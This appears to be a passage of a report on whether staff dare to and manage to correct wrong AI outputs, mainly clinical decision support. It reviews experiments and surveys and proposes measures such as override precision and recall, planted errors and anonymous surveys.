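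Jiang and colleagues found that nurses' worry about liability was almost unrelated to psychological safety, with an estimated correlation of 0.05. The liability questions covered clinical errors, unclear law and professional accountability. A nurse can be confident that her colleagues won't blame her and still fear an investigation. If this holds elsewhere, employers will need to address anxiety about the law separately from how safe staff feel in their teams. Worry about liability may also stop some nurses who like the system from planning to use it, but the evidence was weak, with a confidence interval that included zero.

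### Physicians who could refuse unsafe advice

People may not do what they say they intend to, especially when an output is dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians worked in a mock ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI system. The physician could revise the doses, and had to say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

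The researchers had invented all the recommendations. For two of the six patients the advice was unsafe, with an extreme overdose or underdose.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. There were twice as many safe recommendations as unsafe ones, so about 40% of the recommendations physicians stopped were safe.

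Physicians on real wards would probably catch fewer unsafe doses. Those in the study were designed to look wrong to most specialists, and nobody was in a hurry. The physicians also knew that the system had passed tests only on past records, which gave them a reason to be wary.

Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped unsafe recommendations about as often as seniors (79% and 83%). They asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. Juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, a difference too small to mean much.

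This contrasts sharply with the aircrew who kept quiet in front of their captains. But Festor and colleagues asked every physician, for every patient, whether they wanted senior help, so physicians did not have to decide to call a consultant or face a tired one on the phone. A routine question like this may help staff escalate even if they are still afraid to. If so, hospitals could copy it cheaply.

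Colleagues could also persuade physicians to reverse a correct refusal. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the physician to accept the unsafe advice. Thirty-six physicians held firm. The other two, both juniors, had decided to stop the advice, but the nurse persuaded them to accept it. Two people are too few to estimate how often this happens. Research on speaking up usually treats colleagues as the people who hear an objection, but here the colleague argued for accepting the AI's advice.

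Eye-tracking glasses worked for half the physicians. These physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look more at its explanations or go back more often to the patient's chart or monitor. This suggests that most of them probably just knew the dose was wrong. That ability would not help a nurse facing a subtle error, or an error in a field she knows less well.

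Festor and colleagues did not measure psychological safety. Their physicians had the authority to refuse the AI's advice, could usually see the danger, and risked little by refusing in front of a researcher. Most refused under those conditions, which supports the view that authority and expertise can do much to help staff override AI, even without any special effort to make them feel safe. The study can't show whether the physicians would have refused if the head of the department had chosen the software and was standing by the bed.

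### When agreeing with the machine looks weak

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) found a setting where people who worried about their reputation went against the AI, although they might be expected to go along with it. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, and analysed the results for 449. Workers chose an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. The AI was right 85% of the time, and no worker matched that accuracy unaided.

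Workers knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that the scores would help decide who came back for a second job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third, the specialist saw only how many final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers switched on 26.2% of images when the specialist could see their switches, instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated the other workers rejecting extra recommendations at random, accuracy fell by almost the same amount.

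The workers seem to have been protecting their image as people who trust their own judgement. After the task, they chose whether the employer's public feedback would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their judgement. Of the workers who expected the feedback to also mention their AI use, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% of those whose AI use was private.

Their fear was reasonable. Almog later had some of the returning workers score one another, and paid them for picking people who would be accurate. The scorers gave about one point more for each extra percentage point of accuracy and took away 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of AI reliance. Accepting three more AI recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one answer wrong.

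Almog's model shows why visibility can push people in either direction. A worker has confidence *p* in her own answer, and the AI has a chance *κ* of being right, which is 0.85 in this task. If only accuracy counts, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is lower than *κ*. If the evaluator also sees her switches and dislikes them, she should switch only when *p* is lower than *κ − λ*, where *λ* is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers.

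With the penalty the returning workers imposed, *λ* is about 0.36 and the threshold falls to 0.49. A worker who expected such an evaluator would do best to keep an answer she was 60% sure of, even though the AI's was 85% likely to be right. If the evaluator admires people who use AI, *λ* is negative and the threshold rises. At *λ* = −0.10, she would abandon an answer she was 94% sure of for an AI answer that was 85% likely to be right. Accuracy falls in both cases because she no longer always picks the answer more likely to be right.

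Almog's freelancers overrode the AI too much because agreeing with it looked weak. Disagreeing may look worse in a company whose chief executive has just praised the AI system to investors, or whose managers set targets for its use, so being observed there could lead staff to override too little. Psychological safety should reduce both problems, since it makes people less afraid of looking bad. We should therefore expect it to increase overrides in some workplaces, decrease them in others, and make them more accurate in both. Fear of looking bad might also have played a part in Timișoara, but few people would have seen a nurse dismiss an alert, so fatigue seems the more likely explanation.

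Reassurance did not help in Almog's experiment. He told half the workers whose switches were visible that the specialist had heard about their strong records and had no reason to doubt their quality. They avoided the AI as much as the others did. Some said the praise had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. One message to a stranger is a poor test of psychological safety, but the result suggests that praising staff is not enough to stop them avoiding AI.

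### Pressure to keep AI mistakes quiet

A poll by GoTo, a company that sells IT software, suggests that some employers discourage staff from speaking up about AI errors. IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* reports the results, which GoTo published in September. In the poll, 31% of employees felt an unspoken pressure to keep quiet about AI-related mistakes. Another 14% said they had reported an AI error to a leader, who told them to keep it secret. GoTo's chief commercial officer, Peter Mahoney, attributed the pressure to companies' wish to appear forward-looking and to show that AI is delivering results.

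These figures deserve caution because they come from a vendor with products to sell, and IT Brew gives no sample size or method. An "AI-related mistake" could also mean an employee's careless use of a chatbot, which people have ordinary reasons to hide. In the poll, 83% feared blame or dismissal over such a mistake, which seems to reflect worry about their own errors more than the software's.

The 14% had already spoken up, so kinder teammates would not have changed the leader's answer. The next person with a similar problem may reasonably conclude that reporting it is pointless. But IT Brew does not say how many employees had reported an error, so we can't tell whether leaders hushed up most reports or only a few.

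Jayshree Seth has led the adoption of generative AI in a global research and development organisation. In *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, she and Edmondson (2026) argue that AI errors create "trust ambiguity", in which people lose confidence both in the outputs and in their own judgement. When a colleague gets something wrong, the team can ask how she reached her answer and work out what to do next time, but that conversation is much harder when the error comes from an opaque system.

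This is an argument for managers rather than a research finding, but it identifies a problem that fear alone doesn't explain. A nurse who can't tell whether she or the score is mistaken may never form an objection. The two junior physicians who gave way to the scripted nurse may have been in this position. Seth and Edmondson recommend that leaders admit their own mistakes, encourage experiments with the technology, and agree in advance how the team will handle failures. The last seems the most useful to the uncertain nurse, since the team could agree that she should call someone even when she isn't sure.

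### Using AI to contradict a colleague

AI can also make it easier to disagree with other people. For *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) filmed 180 intensive-care physicians and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital treating a simulated patient in teams of four. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts itself to the patient's breathing, and everyone had worked with it for at least six months.

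The researchers coded 9,850 behaviours and analysed which tended to follow which. In the better-performing half of the teams, people who had just consulted the ventilator's data were more likely than chance would predict to voice a doubt or contradict a teammate (z = 5.09, where a value beyond ±1.96 is unlikely to be luck). The other teams showed no clear pattern (z = 0.87). After getting information from a human colleague, people in the better-performing teams were less likely than chance would predict to speak up (z = −2.06). The result for the other teams was similar but fell just short of the usual threshold (z = −1.92).

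In this study, speaking up meant contradicting a person, often with the machine's help. In one of the paper's examples, a team member rejects a colleague's diagnosis by pointing to the breathing patterns on the ventilator. So the study does not show that anyone was willing to tell the team the ventilator was wrong.

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to speak on the AI's behalf because they are less afraid of personal blame. One of the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson identified, that you need solid data before you speak, would have the same effect, since the ventilator supplies the data. Another possible explanation is that a question to a colleague is usually followed by an answer, which leaves less room for a contradiction. Speaking up was about equally common in the better and worse teams, so how often people spoke up does not explain why some teams did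 better.

In a second 2026 article, published in Harvard Business Review, Seth and Edmondson describe office workers using generative AI in a similar way. Some use it to raise a real concern that they dare not raise themselves, so that the objection appears to come from the software. Others use it to find the right words or to test an argument before making it in person. Seth and Edmondson advise leaders to treat an unsigned, AI-written concern as a sign that someone was afraid to speak, and to respond with curiosity. They also suggest that leaders ask AI for the strongest objections to their own plans, because people tell leaders what they think leaders want to hear. They base all of this on their own observations and give no figures for how common any of it is.

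Bienefeld and colleagues worry that people who hide behind the technology may stop voicing doubts of their own. That would be a serious loss when the technology is wrong. If colleagues have come to expect objections backed by the machine's data, a nurse who disputes a low score because of what she sees at the bedside is in a weaker position than she was before they used the machine.

### Linking safety to correct overrides

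None of the studies described here links measured psychological safety to logged overrides that turned out to be correct. The two surveys measured psychological safety but did not record what respondents did. Safety was not measured in the two experiments that recorded decisions and had a standard for judging them.

| Study | Measured psychological safety? | What it recorded | Could it tell good AI advice from bad? |
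|---|---|---|---|
| Clej and colleagues | Yes | Stated intention to override | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, about the AI system | Stated intention to use the system | No |
| Festor and colleagues | No | Decisions to stop advice in a simulation | Yes |
| Almog | No | Switches to the AI's answer | Yes |
| Bienefeld and colleagues | No | Contradicting teammates | No |

A hospital could close much of this gap by comparing its wards' psychological safety scores with their override logs and patient outcomes. It would need to separate the AI's false alarms from its missed warnings. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm on her screen, but after a missed warning she often has to persuade someone else to act. If psychological safety helps staff correct AI mainly by making that conversation easier, its effect should be largest for missed warnings, and a study that combined the two kinds of error could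 easily overlook it.

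## Measuring whether staff challenge wrong outputs

An organisation can easily count how often its staff override an AI system, but the count does not show whether they are correcting its mistakes. A low override rate, like a lack of complaints, may reflect good software, unnoticed errors or frightened staff. To tell these apart, the organisation needs to know how many outputs were wrong and what staff did about them.

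### Why a raw override rate misleads

Hospitals have been counting overrides for decades, mostly of drug warnings that follow fixed rules. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Many of those alerts may have deserved to be overridden. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. The centre later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, so a doctor could have dismissed nine in ten and been right nearly every time.

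Override rates also vary with the patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts warning that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Emergency clinicians overrode 3 of 75 alerts (4%), while those in family and internal medicine overrode 523 of 1,008 (52%). The gap may reflect differences in their patients rather than in how bold or careful the clinicians are. Across all specialties, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with an earlier record of such a drug and about 4% of the rest. Family doctors probably see more patients who have taken the painkiller before without trouble.

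The software's settings can matter even more. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system stopped 97% of the prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54% of those flagged with a warning, and 1% of those flagged with a reminder. Some alerts reach people at the wrong moment, and dismissing one of these doesn't show courage. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that asks physicians to verify a patient's home medication and fires if they open the task before the pharmacists have done their part.

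### Override precision and recall

Override precision and recall are more informative than the raw override rate. Precision is the share of overrides that were justified, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that staff caught. In this invented example, two teams each receive 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 400 | 1,200 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 200 | 300 |
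| Needless overrides | 200 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 300 | 200 |
| Override rate | 4% | 12% |
| Override precision | 200 / 400 = 50% | 300 / 1,200 = 25% |
| Override recall | 200 / 500 = 40% | 300 / 500 = 60% |

Team B catches more errors, but three in four of its overrides are needless. It misses 200 errors and makes 900 needless overrides, while Team A misses 300 errors and makes 200 needless overrides. Team B misses 100 fewer errors but makes 700 more needless overrides, so it does better only if a missed error is more than seven times as bad as a needless override.

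On a hospital ward, a missed error may well be that much worse, since it can mean a death, while a needless override may mean an hour of extra observation. For software that sorts customer emails, Team A is probably better. If nobody overrode anything, the total loss would be 500*m*. Team A improves on that only if a missed error is worse than a needless override, and Team B only if it is more than three times as bad.

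A manager can't tell whether staff are catching errors just because their override rate is close to the system's error rate, as Team A's 4% is to the system's 5%. A team that overrode 500 outputs at random would match the error rate exactly and catch only about 25 of the 500 errors.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because it only requires checking the overrides, while recall requires knowing which errors staff let through. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both for an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published papers. Researchers checked 316 mistakes that the tool had flagged and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They then inserted 90 known mistakes into papers, and the tool found 60% of them. An employer can test its own reviewers similarly, by checking their overrides and by inserting known errors into the outputs they review.

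### Logs of overrides and escalations

To work out precision from a log, an organisation needs to know what staff did instead of following the output and how the case turned out. Singh and colleagues recommend recording both, along with the patient's condition, the AI's recommendation, and whether the clinician accepted, changed or rejected it. The outcome can still mislead, because if a nurse overrides a low score and watches the patient closely, early treatment may prevent a collapse and make the low score look correct. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to judge each case on what the nurse could have known at the time.

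An override doesn't always mean that the output was wrong. Singh and colleagues list five reasons a clinician might override a recommendation: the clinician has information that the system lacks, disagrees on the same information, lacks the time or staff to follow the advice, has to follow a local protocol, or lacks the skill or confidence to carry the advice out. Only the first two suggest an error. In one of their examples, a nurse practitioner two years out of training refers a heart patient to a cardiologist because he has never started a patient on the recommended drug. If 35 of 50 clinicians did the same, a simple count of overrides would make the recommendation look bad, when the clinicians actually needed support in using the drug. Singh and colleagues, who work at the company Altitude, have not yet reported tests of their framework.

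Asking people to choose a reason from a menu is less informative than it should be, because the menu can leave out disagreement with the advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, physicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of these overrides, they said that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. The menu had no option for thinking the advice was wrong. Some physicians wrote in the comment box that it was wrong, while others wrote that the decision belonged to another doctor.

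Acceptances are also hard to interpret. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study in Dutch healthcare, clinicians started from the AI's draft in 529 of 919 replies. A click log would record this as a 58% acceptance rate. But only 227 of those replies kept more than a tenth of the suggested text, so clinicians largely rewrote most of the drafts they started from.

To estimate recall, someone must therefore re-examine a random sample of the outputs that staff accepted. Suppose an auditor checks 400 of the 9,600 outputs that Team A accepted and finds 12 errors. Scaled up to all 9,600, that implies 288 missed errors and a recall of about 41%, close to the true figure. But with only 12 errors in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 57%. A single audit of this size could not reliably show that Team B catches more.

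In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes for four kinds of error and rated how much harm each error could have done if uncorrected. Rating harm is worth copying, because catching only 40% of errors is far worse if the missed ones are dangerous. The auditor should preferably be someone other than the person who approved the output, because the approver may well miss the same error again.

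Counting the defects found after review is a check that takes less effort. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether each defect was found during review, after review, or only once the work was in use. Reviewers missed every defect in the last two groups, but the count leaves out errors that nobody ever finds.

The number of escalations misleads in much the same way as the number of overrides. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that few people may use an objection procedure because they do not know about it or fear that using it will harm them. It recommends also tracking how long objections take, how many lead to a correction, and whether the same problem comes back. A hospital could record these for each concern a nurse raises.

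### Planting known errors

An organisation can directly estimate recall, the share of errors that staff catch, by planting errors, because it knows the right answers in advance. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two long-standing examples from the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often they spot them, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results regulators know but withhold from them. Pistillo and colleagues propose inserting flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how many of them staff override. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI work inside the leading AI companies.

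An organisation can plant errors and vary how reviewers have to correct them to find out whether staff miss errors or notice them but don't raise them. Suppose nurses correct 70% of planted errors when they can change the score privately on a screen, but only 35% when they have to phone a doctor. The nurses noticed many of the errors they did not raise, so fear or the trouble of phoning is a likelier explanation for the gap than inattention. The hospital could also ask each nurse privately, straight after the test, whether the score had looked right.

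It is also useful to compare how the same people perform without the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI in software development, recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. A nurse who cannot recognise a deteriorating patient without a score needs clinical training, which encouragement to speak up won't provide.

The kinds of errors planted in a test strongly affect its result. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. A test that plants only false statements will therefore probably overestimate how well reviewers catch errors. Experts also have to agree that the planted errors are errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports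 an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented statement, about a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented statement, and the least experienced left it in. But when the physicians wrote their own notes on the six cases with omissions, they left out the same item 58% of the time, which suggests that they did not think it important.

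Tests like these probably overstate how many real errors people catch. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The samples also tend to be small. If a team catches 20 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Five planted errors are far too few to give a useful estimate of one person's catch rate.

Secret tests could also damage the candour that the organisation is trying to measure. Staff should agree to planted errors beforehand, without knowing when they will appear. In a hospital, a planted score should belong to an invented patient or a simulation, so that nobody treats or neglects a real person because of it. Someone should be ready to stop the exercise if the ward becomes busy, and the team should learn soon afterwards which score was planted. Managers should receive results only for whole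 teams.

### Anonymous surveys adapted to AI

Surveys can reach what logs miss, such as a doubt that a nurse kept to herself. Edmondson's seven-item scale measures how safe a team feels in general. The statements about AI in the Shanghai survey come closer, but they do not ask what anyone actually did. An employer will learn more by adding questions about recent events:

- In the past month, did you think an output was wrong and let it stand?
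- If so, was it because you were unsure, thought it too minor, worried how someone would react, were not allowed to change it, or expected nothing to happen?
- The last time you reported a wrong output, did anyone tell you what happened next?

These questions are suggestions, and nobody has validated them. They follow the steps from a wrong output to its correction, so the answers can show which step is failing, which a single average score for "safety with AI" cannot do.

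A survey cannot count errors that respondents did not notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who use AI note-taking, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. A GP who finds few errors may have a good tool or may be skimming the notes. The survey also found that 41% corrected nearly all the documentation, but "correcting" could mean fixing a wrong dose or rewriting a clumsy sentence.

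Frightened staff may also give reassuring answers if they doubt that a survey is anonymous, and in a team of four the manager can often guess who wrote what. The most fearful teams could then appear safe. Combining the results of small teams before reporting them helps, and a low response rate should raise suspicion.

### Interviews about the last silence

Interviews are the best way to find out why someone said nothing. Most of the 40 employees Milliken and her colleagues interviewed could recall an issue they had felt unable to raise, so interviewers do not need to find unusual respondents. They should ask about one occasion, such as "When did you last think a score was wrong and leave it alone?", because general questions about speaking up tend to get general opinions.

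This resembles the critical decision method, an established technique in which researchers take experts back through an unusual incident to learn what they noticed and how they judged it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, draw on it in their method for collecting the exceptions that written procedures leave out. They advise asking anyone who answers "it depends" which fact would have settled the case. The same question works well for finding out why someone stayed silent. If a nurse says a blood result would have settled her doubt, she lacked information. If she says she would have spoken up had the consultant been off duty, she was probably afraid of the consultant.

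A few interviews cannot show how common a problem is, because people remember dramatic cases better than dull ones. Someone who knows that a patient later died may also remember doubting the AI output more strongly than she did at the time. The interviewer should not be the interviewee's manager or anyone responsible for making the AI system look successful.

### Reading the results together

Each instrument has a different weakness, so the pattern of results across them is more informative than any one result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions for overseeing an AI system that largely match the steps from a wrong output to its correction. It adds that the overseer needs the relevant information and a workable way to intervene. The table shows the likely results from the instruments when a particular step fails and when none does.

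| Likely cause | Planted errors | Logs and audits | Surveys and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | Staff miss them even when asked in private | Few overrides, and many errors among accepted outputs | Few doubts and little fear |
| Not daring | Staff identify them in private but do not raise them | Fewer challenges when certain senior people are present | Staff recall doubts they hid and name whose reaction they feared |
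| Not being permitted | Staff object, but the output stands | Blocked overrides, workarounds and many requests for approval | Staff say they may not change outputs, or do not know who may |
| Not being heard | Staff raise them at first and less often later | Slow or missing answers, and the same error returning | Staff say that nothing happens |
| No failure: the system is usually right | Staff catch most of them | Few overrides, and few errors among accepted outputs | Few doubts, and recent examples of successful challenges |

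The first and last rows look the same in a survey and in a raw override rate. Only planting errors or auditing accepted outputs can distinguish them, so an organisation that can add only one measure to its override count should choose one of these.

Teams will often match two rows. Staff who get no answers when they report errors may stop looking for them, and the team then looks like one that doesn't notice errors. Some failures fit none of the rows. For example, when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the checking to the other.

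### Oversight that exists only on paper

In 2026 several writers argued that human review of AI can become a formality. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight". An organisation can point to a named reviewer who approves every output, but the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to make an independent judgement. Kasneci and Kasneci write that when a reviewer approves most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be ceremonial, and the organisation should not confuse the two.

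Managers can create this situation without intending to. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. If a proper check takes three minutes and a reviewer receives 60 outputs an hour, she can check only 20 and must accept the other 40 without review, even if she feels safe with her colleagues.

Kasneci and Kasneci propose measuring the average review time per case, the share of planted errors that reviewers detect, and the rates of override and escalation for safety-critical recommendations. They also suggest checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. They describe these indicators as illustrative rather than validated. Review time is the weakest of them, since a reviewer can leave a case open without working on it.

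*Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a stricter test, under which someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing at all. The test is reasonable only when the reviewer has seen enough outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%, so a reviewer with no overrides after 100 outputs has almost certainly missed something. The chance that 10 in a row are all correct is about 60%. If only one output in a thousand is wrong, even a perfect reviewer will usually have nothing to override in the first 100.

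*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the freelancers in Almog's experiment did. The organisation can then see how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers should give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. If only disagreement requires an explanation, a tired reviewer saves time by agreeing.

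None of these indicators makes a good target. A manager who requires everyone to override at least 5% of outputs will get needless overrides, and the records will look better. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* similarly warns that a high correction rate does not prove that oversight is good, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

### Named records and candour

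Recording names makes a log more useful, because an investigator can ask the nurse what she saw and a trainer can find out who needs help with a particular kind of case. Singh and colleagues propose a framework that goes further by estimating a capability score between 0 and 1 for each clinician in each area of medicine and updating it over time. This could keep the software from learning from an inexperienced clinician's mistaken overrides. But it would also give the hospital a running estimate of every clinician's competence, and a clinician who knew this might hesitate to record an override they were unsure about.

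Li and Zhao describe the same conflict using the anthropologist Julian Orr's study of copier technicians, who learned from one another's stories about difficult repairs that the official manuals did not cover. If an employer records such a story with a name and date, more people can learn from it, but the technician has a reason to leave out the embarrassing part or not tell it at all.

Fewer entries in the log may then look like an improvement. Li and Zhao call this "silence-induced false stability" and show how it undermines a common statistical argument. If 300 cases in a row reveal no new kind of failure, an organisation can be 95% confident that new kinds occur in no more than about 1% of cases (ln 20 divided by 300). But this assumes that staff report every failure. If they report only one in five, the same result is compatible with a rate of about 5%.

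An organisation can reduce the conflict in three main ways, each with a cost.

- **Aggregation:** Managers see override precision and recall for a team or department, never for a person. They lose the ability to help an individual, and very small teams remain identifiable.
- **Delay:** Managers receive case details only after some months, when tempers have cooled and a single shift is harder to recognise. The defect itself can't wait, so the people who maintain the software need to hear about it at once, without the name.
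- **Separation from performance review:** A safety team keeps the named records, and managers may not use them for appraisal, pay or discipline. Staff have to believe this, and one breach could undo years of it. The law may also limit what an employer can promise about who will see the data.

Li and Zhao also suggest separating the raw story from the lesson drawn from it. A few investigators could read the nurse's full account, while everyone else would learn only that the software gives low scores to confused patients with normal blood pressure. Their paper is conceptual and contains no data on whether any of these arrangements keeps people candid. A hospital could test an arrangement by introducing it on some wards before others and planting the same errors on all of them. If nurses start reporting a larger share of the planted errors where names are better protected, but the share they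 notice in private stays the same, weaker protection of names was probably keeping some of them quiet.

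## Deciding who may override, and on what grounds

Protecting staff who override an AI system makes sense only if their overrides do more good than harm. In two large studies of real decisions, people who overruled an algorithm usually made the results worse.

### Overrides that made decisions worse

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for routine service jobs similar to data entry. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired one applicant and passed over a higher-rated one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them.

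Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in the exception rate was associated with 6% to 7% shorter job tenure. Green applicants whom a manager first passed over and hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. In the six firms that recorded hourly output, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers, which might have made up for the shorter stays.

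The study's data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned him down looks as if he had overruled the test. The pattern held in the subset of cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. The study still compares managers who chose to make many exceptions with those who chose to make few, so it does not show that any particular exception was a mistake.

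American bail judges did no better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 decisions by 62 judges on whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended release or detention by adding up points for factors such as earlier arrests, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. It is hard to tell how often they were right, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence. Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of judges to cases to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look inaccurate just for releasing more people.

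The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

An employer could not have identified the good judges from their CVs. They had about as much experience as the weaker judges and overrode the algorithm about as often, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a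 serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

Laboratory experiments show a similar loss, except where people were better than the AI to begin with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

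One research team got both results with the same experimental design. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

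All this evidence predates current AI systems. Physicians' refusals did better in the more recent London simulation by Festor and colleagues. About 41% of the recommendations the physicians stopped were safe, so their refusals were worthwhile unless a needless refusal was more than 1.4 times as harmful as an unsafe dose. But the unsafe recommendations were easy to spot. A more accurate system will make fewer errors, and probably subtler ones, so staff who override it as freely as the bail judges did could do more harm than the judges did.

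### Call screeners and a faulty score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some evidence on the other side. They decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be taken into care or reported again. Officials later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong information, often zeros for events that were in the family's records. Most of the resulting scores were nearly right, but some errors were large enough to change whether county policy called for an investigation.

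In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a fault that made the tool display some wrong scores as a natural experiment. They found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when the tool marked a case for mandatory investigation, which screeners could decline only with a supervisor's approval.

The screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, while the bail judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. This may explain much of the difference, since people can correct a system only when they know something it has missed or got wrong.

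De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the faulty scores with the scores a working tool would have produced, not with what later happened to the children. Their study is therefore good evidence that the screeners noticed something wrong, but weaker evidence that their overrides protected anyone.

### A threshold for overriding

Whether to override an output depends on the chance that it is wrong (*p*), the harm a needless override would do (*c*), and the harm a missed error would do (*m*).

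| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Override | *c* | 0 |
| Accept | 0 | *m* |

Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, because it does harm only if the output was right. Accepting has an expected cost of *pm*. Overriding is therefore better when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *m*)

Suppose that failing to closely observe a patient who needs it is ten times as bad as observing one who doesn't. The nurse should then override a low score whenever she sees more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) that it is wrong, even if she thinks it is probably right. If she overrides right at that threshold, ten out of eleven of her overrides will be needless, but each will still have been the right decision.

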